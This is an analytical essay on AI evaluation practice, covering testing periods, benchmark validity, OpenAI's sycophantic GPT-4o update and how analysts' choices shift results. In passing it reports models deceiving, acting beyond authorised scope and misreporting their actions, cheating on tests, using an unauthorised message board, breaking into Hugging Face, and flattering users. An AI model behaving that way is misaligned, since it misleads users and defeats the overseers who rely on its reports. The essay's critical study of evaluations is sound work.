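Automation is a stronger answer to the shortage of runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that tests the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. If a fault never appeared in 3,000 varied scenarios, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for 300 scenarios. This bound applies only to the kinds of situation in the audit, and only if the software that checks the results detects the fault. Anthropic has also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

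Automated tests also need people to build and check them. Under time pressure, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 help debug the tests used to evaluate it. So a deadline can affect the quality of automated tests, even if computers can run them overnight.

A short test can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it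 accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch because of its own tests is good evidence that test results can outweigh commercial pressure. It is much weaker evidence that those tests are long enough, because the faults were apparently common enough to give the model a worse score than the previous one, which made them easier to detect than a rare failure. The public also has no comparable way to learn about faults that the tests missed in models OpenAI did release.

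Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that tests of single agents may not predict how agents behave in groups. Group tests are likely to cost more because each run involves many agents and produces more output for people to read.

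### Should there be a minimum testing period?

A minimum period would stop developers from gaining an advantage by testing for less time than their competitors. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to setting one. It asks developers to give evaluation teams, including outside evaluators, enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and suggests at least 20 business days as adequate for most risks and methods. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5, ten business days, although it was not testing the model's compliance with the code.

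The code's figure is guidance about what is adequate, not a fixed waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a stricter rule that would apply before a developer uses a model inside the company. Staff may give a new model access to code and computers long before the public can use it, so a test just before release would come too late to prevent harm during internal use.

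Under the proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, or short fingerprint, of each checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. A legislature would set the period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the waiting period. In an emergency, an auditor could let a developer use one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

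Developers could continue to train a checkpoint during the wait before staff could use it. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Allowing it keeps a steady supply of models to test, but a newer version may exist by the time people finish testing the old one. The newer version would then need its own wait.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before such internal use, which Amodei said could increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

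This wait is mainly meant to slow the process by which AI systems help to build better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, argue that it would have little effect on that process because researchers could keep using the previous model. Using an existing forecasting model of AI progress, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Their estimate depends on the forecasting model's assumptions and doesn't measure how many faults people would find during the wait. Even if the wait hardly slowed research, it could still give evaluators useful time to look for faults.

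The value of a longer testing period depends partly on how the time is used. A team that can make 300 runs a day would make 3,000 in ten days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. In 90 days it would make 27,000, enough for the same chance of seeing one that occurs once in 9,000 runs. But a developer could also make 27,000 runs in ten days by paying for more computers, so the number of runs alone is a weak argument for a longer testing period.

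A short testing period is harder to make up for when people need to read results, invent new tests and follow up on what they find. Some behaviour may also take time to develop. annawang expects tests to need more time in future because problems with groups of agents, long tasks and memory are harder to bring out in short tests. At OpenAI, staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A ten-day test might have revealed the message board, but people would still have had to recognise it as a warning.

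## When do people trust a benchmark score too much?

People sometimes set aside a warning because test results are good. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release the update.

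### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat and personality. Safety tests checked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

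The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during this testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of that process either.

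A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good results. OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because users had liked the model, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

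Press reports suggest that the testers' warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says that staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, the team found HH too sycophantic, and managers approved it anyway because they put engagement first. OpenAI's account and the press reports agree that testers raised a concern and that the company gave more weight to the A/B test.

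The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had, among other changes, rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answer that users had given a thumbs-up. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

Hindsight also makes it easy to give the testers too much credit. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they had misgivings about most updates, managers had less reason to act on this one.

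OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of poor test results, so that decision doesn't show what it would do if the scores were good and only the testers objected.

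### Do benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people use it to measure. OpenAI's A/B test was probably a valid measure of what users liked in the short term, but a poor measure of whether the model was good for them. An accurate score can therefore still lead people to the wrong conclusion.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, for those about benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A language model screened out most of these, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445 for full review. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks, how it scored them and what its makers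 concluded.

Most papers (78%) defined the quality their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" includes. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their material from readily available data. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

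The last figure matters because small differences between models' scores can easily arise by chance. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of getting any question right, and each answers 200 questions. Their scores will differ by five points or more over a quarter of the time. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader may think the higher-scoring model is better.

Even a benchmark with many questions can have a systematic gap. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Format requirements can also make scores too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structure, and a model that solves the problem but gets the structure wrong may receive no credit.

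The review measures what researchers reported, so a benchmark reported without evidence of validity could still be a good one. The reviewers also had to make judgements, and when they reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The sample consists of published academic benchmarks, which may be better or worse than the private tests companies use before a release.

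### An agent that scored 38% by doing nothing

Benchmarks for AI agents are harder to get right because an agent can take many steps and produce changed files or a finished program instead of a short answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such a test can go wrong. First, the task may be possible to complete without the skill being tested, or impossible even with it. Second, the score may not correctly reflect whether the agent completed the task.

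They turned these problems into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in how their makers reported results. The table lists some of the flaws and their effects.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counts as success | An agent that gave only empty answers scored 38% |
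| KernelBench, fast code for graphics chips | The automatic checks tried too narrow a range of inputs | Scores for correct code were 31 percentage points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | Some tests missed important cases, so wrong fixes could pass | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | The scorer made errors when matching text answers | Scores were 5.2% too high |

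An agent that gave only empty answers scored higher on τ-bench than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A buyer who saw only the GPT-4o score might have thought the agent could handle a third of customers' requests. An agent that does nothing costs almost nothing to run, and its score gives readers a baseline for judging other agents.

The KernelBench problem is easy to reproduce with ReLU, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a checker tries only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

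The KernelBench figure is an estimate of how much real scores were inflated. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without completing a single task, but this doesn't mean that the agents on its leaderboard had done so. Such loopholes matter more as models become more likely to use them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tests.

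Flaws can also lower scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format made performance look 5.3% worse. They recommend checking for odd patterns in a trial run. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

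### Right once or right every time?

A benchmark with sound questions and correct scoring can still give a misleading idea of how reliable a model is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants.

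The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers then used six runs of each question to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and small differences in single-try scores became much larger.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
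|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

A drop like this is partly arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some runs. Someone who tries one of these inconsistently answered questions once can easily conclude that the model can reliably answer it.

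The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The test therefore contains an unusually large share of questions likely to cause errors, and the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Most of the errors (73%) were visual, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, so the result is less informative about text-only work. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted, and counting Claude Opus 5.5's as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

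Individual volunteers also made mistakes. They got 91% of the original questions right, even after the researchers removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers to answer every variant four times, so the test can't show whether people are more consistent than the best models.

Which score to use depends on what happens after a mistake. Someone who asks for one answer and checks it can reasonably use the single-try score. But a company that runs the same step thousands of times without checking needs to know how consistently the model gets it right, and the single-try score will make the model look safer than it is.

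### Who relies on these scores?

There is little direct evidence of how developers, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work with AI in universities, companies and policy. They were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but those who had to make product or policy decisions often found the scores insufficient for judging whether a model was good enough for real use. This suggests that practitioners may be more sceptical of scores than critics of benchmarks assume. However, 19 people can't represent the whole field, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do shortly before a launch.

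The interviewees' distinction is sensible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the capabilities index that Epoch compiles from benchmark results, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index could be right about which models are best, but a buyer would also need to know whether the best is good enough. Hong's result applies to Epoch's own tasks and standard, and another employer might be easier to satisfy.

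### Are impressions any better?

METR's best-known experiment gives strong reason not to rely only on the opinions of people who use the models, even though benchmark scores may mislead. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

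Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times were the programmers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so their records contradicted their overall impression. To form that impression, they had to imagine how long the work would have taken the other way.

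The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help, and only 44% had used the study's main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI is unhelpful in other settings. The models they tested are also now very old.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One wanted to avoid tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.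 The trial therefore tended to leave out the tasks where AI would have helped most.

METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This small pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone.

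People's own estimates of how much AI helps them remain high. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Both estimates can be true, because someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week but wasn't worth a week's work.

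METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Still, METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with measured effects in the same group, its own trial with 16 programmers. That trial is good evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong, but it doesn't establish whether they are always too high, or by how much.

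### How 11 out of 16 became 16 out of 16

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have to make a stronger case that the model was safe. Anthropic had designed tests so that a low score would rule this ability out, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one set of research tasks, for example, it scored 0.61, just above the limit of 0.60. The benchmarks were saturated, meaning the model did too well for its scores to be useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

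The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffold would probably let it replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic directly contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the system card's main summary of the results, Anthropic then states that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

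Anthropic had good reasons to ask. Several of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as saying the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. METR's trial also gives some reason to be more suspicious of enthusiastic answers than doubtful ones. Outsiders know the answers changed because the company published the original split.

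However, the system card describes no similar conversation with the 11 who said no. If two of them had been thinking of a harder standard, nobody would have found out. Questioning only the yes answers, like checking only disappointing test runs, could push the result in only one direction, here towards the conclusion that the model was below the threshold. The five also reconsidered knowing that their employer had questioned their answers. A fairer check would have put the same follow-up questions to all 16, ideally through someone who didn't know how each had first answered.

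Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would be too many. It says it would expect many, from most parts of the company, if a model had reached the threshold. Five out of 16 might not have been enough to change the decision, so the follow-up may have affected how reassuring the survey looked more than the decision itself. Even with no yes answers from the 16, up to about one in six of all technical staff could still think the answer was yes, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the 16 were a random sample.

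The survey also asked how much more productive the model made people. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in productivity gains, because Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead, and defining the question more carefully.

Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of its case, calling it "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had some other evidence, including real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level person would have found straightforward. It also wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. More recently, METR relied on a test score together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a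 substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

### When should one kind of evidence overrule the other?

Whether to trust a score over people's judgement depends on what each could have detected. The people who tested GPT-4o could observe its manner directly, and none of the scores covered sycophancy, so good scores didn't address their concern. The programmers in METR's trial were estimating something they couldn't observe, and the trial measured it. Their confidence was no reason to doubt the measurement, although there were other reasons not to apply it to different people or newer models.

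An impression can also justify delaying a launch even when it is too weak to justify cancelling it. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 4 of the 5 faulty ones and 19 of the 95 good ones, so only 4 of their 23 objections, or about 17%, would be right. But a 17% chance of a serious fault is more than three times the usual 5%, and a few days' delay to write a test for whatever bothers the testers would do far less harm than releasing a faulty model to millions of people. A developer could replace these invented figures with real ones by recording its testers' objections and what happened afterwards.

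Using impressions to declare a model safe is harder to justify. A tester who has seen a model flatter someone knows that it can happen, but one who doubts that a model could do a researcher's job may not have seen it at its best. For example, on one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made a program 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

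## How far can analysts' choices move a result?

Both figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are correct, and Anthropic could have defended publishing either one. Evaluators make many choices like this between the raw runs and the published number. Statisticians call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. The table lists eight, with examples mostly from tests described earlier.

| Choice | Example | Result under different choices |
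|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Llama-3.1 405B on a reading test, with basic instructions or with a carefully improved prompt | 73.3 and 77.5, or 82.7 |
| Scaffold | Time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with METR's scaffold or OpenAI's | 2 hours 42 minutes, or under 1 hour |
| Number of attempts | o1 on 40 cybersecurity challenges, with one attempt or ten | 35% or 45% |
| Exclusions | Time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with or without seven faulty tasks | 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 28 minutes |
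| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating runs failed, dropped or passed | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Grader | One set of answers, with a lenient or a strict cutoff for a successful attack | 4.6% or 1.3% |
| Statistical model | How much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Comparison group | The same estimate, with Anthropic's models only or every developer's | 1.9 or 1.4 times |

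If each of the eight choices had only two defensible options, there would be 256 (2^8) ways to analyse a single test. The choices can also affect one another. For example, METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, which changes how much the treatment of cheating matters.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect, so a fixed analysis should have produced a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender, and drop one of the conditions. When they could try all four options, they got a significant result 61% of the time.

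### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The last two rows of the table come from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found that, since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

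Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models. The wider range comes instead from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

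An invented example shows how assumptions about the spread of task difficulty can change whether progress seems to speed up. Suppose successive models raise a benchmark score from 50% to 73% in one year and to 95% in the next, and each model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, ability rises by 23 units and then 22, so progress has not sped up. If difficulty follows a normal bell curve, very hard tasks are scarce, so a model has to improve a lot to gain the last few points. Ability then grew about 1.7 times as fast in the second year. With a logistic curve, which has slightly more tasks at the extremes, it grew about 2.0 times as fast.

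METR's result also depends on which models it includes. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were available. The public models alone could also fit a single jump in ability followed by growth at the old rate, but this is hard to reconcile with the internal models.

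There could still have been both a jump and faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic's first Mythos model arrived, and found a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are one reader's rough fits, made with an AI model's help. Including a jump lowers the estimate because the jump accounts for part of the gain. For example, if an index gains 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, its growth rate has doubled, but if 6 of the 30 points came from a single jump, the remaining 24 imply growth only 1.6 times as fast.

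The earlier period matters just as much, because the estimate is a ratio. If the 15-point year was unusually slow and 20 points was normal, the same 30-point gain would be a 1.5-fold speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's slow earlier growth could have raised the estimate.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the cause of Anthropic's speed-up by comparing it with OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic had no similar change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have got the same benefit later, with little contribution from coding agents. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but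 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that judgement, so outsiders can't tell how well it answers the objection.

Epoch AI, which created the original index, found strong evidence of faster progress across the industry in three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, but several other curves also fitted each measure well. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

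### Above or below two?

The range matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy falls in the middle of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. An analyst who preferred a figure of 1.4 could reasonably disagree.

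METR used its team's judgement as well as the index. Most of the team judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval and is probably a better description of what the team knew.

Wording can matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the report's private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

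Small differences also grow when analysts use one estimate to calculate another. Cotra estimates that AI must have made Anthropic's algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. She then uses a simple economic model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so two to three times becomes four to nine times for researchers' work.

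### Scores can move while the trend holds

Some conclusions are much less sensitive to analysts' choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's time horizons, which depend on how long each task takes a person. METR treats these times as exact, although some rest on only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

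If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by timing more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and because newer models' horizons depend more on them, METR would underestimate how fast models are improving.

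Changing the tasks can affect the trend as well. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year. Part of the difference may arise because the newer estimate covers a more recent period.

Data can sometimes help analysts choose between statistical models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going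 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates were also better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fitting, which is a good reason to prefer them.

### The best of ten equal scores

Analysts' choices do the most harm when someone makes them after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. If the scores contain random errors that follow a bell curve, then on average

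highest score = true value + σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(n) is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3.1 points too high.

| Variants tested | m(n) | Average overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
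| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the best one can be sensible. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer can remove the other half by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the second score.

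*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, investigated selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A few companies could test several variants of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had typical errors of 2 points, the best would have looked about 4 points better than it was. The real inflation was probably different, because the variants may not have been equally good and the Arena uses its own rating scale.

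Access to the Arena's data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They also estimate that even a little extra data could improve a model's performance on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. ArenaHard uses a model judge on a fixed set of prompts, so this figure doesn't measure how far a company could rise in the Arena rankings.

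The Arena's operators replied that any company could submit more models for testing, and that it was not unfair to the others if one company chose to do so. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. The first point is a weak defence if only some companies know about private testing or can afford to make many variants. The second is reasonable, but the operators could publish how many variants a company had tried, which would let readers allow for the selection.

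The operators were more receptive to a proposal to show models to voters more evenly, and said they would design a new sampling method. They had tightened their rules earlier that month, after Meta advertised the score of a Llama 4 variant that it had customised to appeal to voters. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

A published score can change after a launch. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% shortly before the launch and 2% about two hours after it. The listed rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes took Astra's rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI later restored both original figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's listed score on a cybersecurity test also rose, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told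 Fortune it was looking into restoring the original score.

### More answers or more raters?

When people do the grading, someone has to decide how to spend a limited number of ratings. A team with enough money for 1,000 could have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or ten people rate each of 100. If the aim is an average score, and raters' errors are independent, the squared standard error is

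(variance between answers) / N + (variance between raters) / (N × K)

where N is the number of answers and K is the number of raters for each. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 between answers and 15 between raters. With 1,000 answers and one rater each, the standard error is about 0.8 points. With 100 answers and ten raters each, it is about 2.1. Extra raters reduce only the second term, so the team should rate more answers.

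This calculation treats disagreement as noise, but sometimes disagreement is part of what evaluators want to know. *Forest vs Tree* (2025), by Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines the smallest number of ratings that can reliably compare two models in such cases. It uses datasets with many ratings per item, and simulations based on them. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure. The smallest budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item, which with 1,000 ratings means fewer than 100 items.

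The best split between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure, and extra raters helped most with measures that use the whole spread of opinion. A team that wants to know what share of people find a joke offensive therefore needs many raters for each joke, while a team checking maths answers would usually do better to spend its money on more answers.

### When 29 teams analysed the same data

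The best-known study of analysts' choices comes from social science. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

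The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior expectations explained much of the variation in their results, so skilled and honest analysts can reach quite different answers. This probably applies less to a simple benchmark score, which mostly involves counting correct answers, than to estimates like METR's, where analysts choose which models to include and what shape of trend to fit.

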